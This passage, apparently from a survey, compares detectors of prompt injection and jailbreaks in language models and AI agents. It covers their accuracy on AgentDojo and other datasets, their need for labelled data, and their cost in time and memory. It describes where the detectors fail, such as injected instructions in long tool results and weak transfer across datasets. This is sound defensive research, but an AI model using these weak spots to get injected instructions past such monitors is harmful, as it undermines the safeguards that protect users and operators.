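Attention Tracker is close to chance on AgentDojo, where the injected instructions are inside long tool results. In the smallest model, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker ignores these heads by design. The AgentDojo figures rest on only 51 examples, split between training and testing, so AttnDA's AUC of 0.94 is a rough estimate. AttnDA also needs training examples from the setting where it is tested. When it was trained on one of the other three datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.62 to 0.65.

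Masking can also help detect attacks on agents. According to Kawasaki and Lee, MELON repeats each step with the user's request masked and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call, because a call that doesn't depend on the user's request probably comes from the injected text. This is the opposite of the test used by masking detectors for classifiers, which look for a response that changes.

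### Trained classifiers and labelled data

Several of these methods are called "training-free", but most still need labelled examples. Kawasaki and Lee object to the term for Attention Tracker because its attention heads are selected using a training set. *TrajGuard* (2026) also calls its detector training-free, though it compares the model's hidden states, as the model writes its answer, with reference data from curated datasets. The detector caught 95% of attacks and took 5.2 milliseconds per token. It can use evidence in the answer that a detector reading only the prompt would miss.

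| Detector | Labelled data | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Two harmful and two harmless prompts | Only in a second version |
| Gradient Cuff | Harmless prompts, for the threshold | None |
| First-token confidence, by Chen and colleagues | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts, to choose the temperature | None, though a second version learns the instruction |
| Single-pass detection | Successful attacks | Support vector machine |
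| Attention Tracker | 30 sentences with and without an injected order | None |
| AttnDA | Clean and injected inputs | Linear classifier |
| PIShield | Clean and injected prompts | Logistic regression on a hidden state |

Training helps when the examples match the attacks. GradSafe's second version adds a logistic regression, which raised the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 0.755 to 0.816. But Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on hidden states, much as PIShield does, and its average AUC was only 0.58 on datasets other than the one it was trained on. In the same test, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. The detectors for classifiers had a similar weakness when they were trained on one attack and tested on another.

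### The cost of a query

Checking a prompt takes more computation when each query produces an answer, because the model runs once for every token it writes. Gradient Cuff may need 110 answers per prompt, while ADDMU runs a much smaller classifier about as many times. Hu and colleagues report that ten times as many queries take only 1.3 times as long when the model generates the answers in parallel.

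*SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, measured longer delays on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model took 0.86 seconds without a defence, 3.23 with GradSafe and 39.76 with Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff reduced the attacks' average success rate from 10.0% to 2.4%, while GradSafe left it at 9.8%. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller relative delay for GradSafe, which took 405 seconds in total, compared with 394 for the model alone and 396 for their own method. The difference may come from answer length, since computing one extra gradient adds little to the time needed for a long answer.

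Memory can be the tighter limit. Attention Tracker needs no extra run, but in Kawasaki and Lee's test, storing the attention weights for a prompt of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. They note that the detector uses only the last token's weights, so a better program could avoid most of this increase. Newer models may also give Attention Tracker fewer attention heads to choose from. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports that a recent Qwen model has full attention in only every fourth layer.
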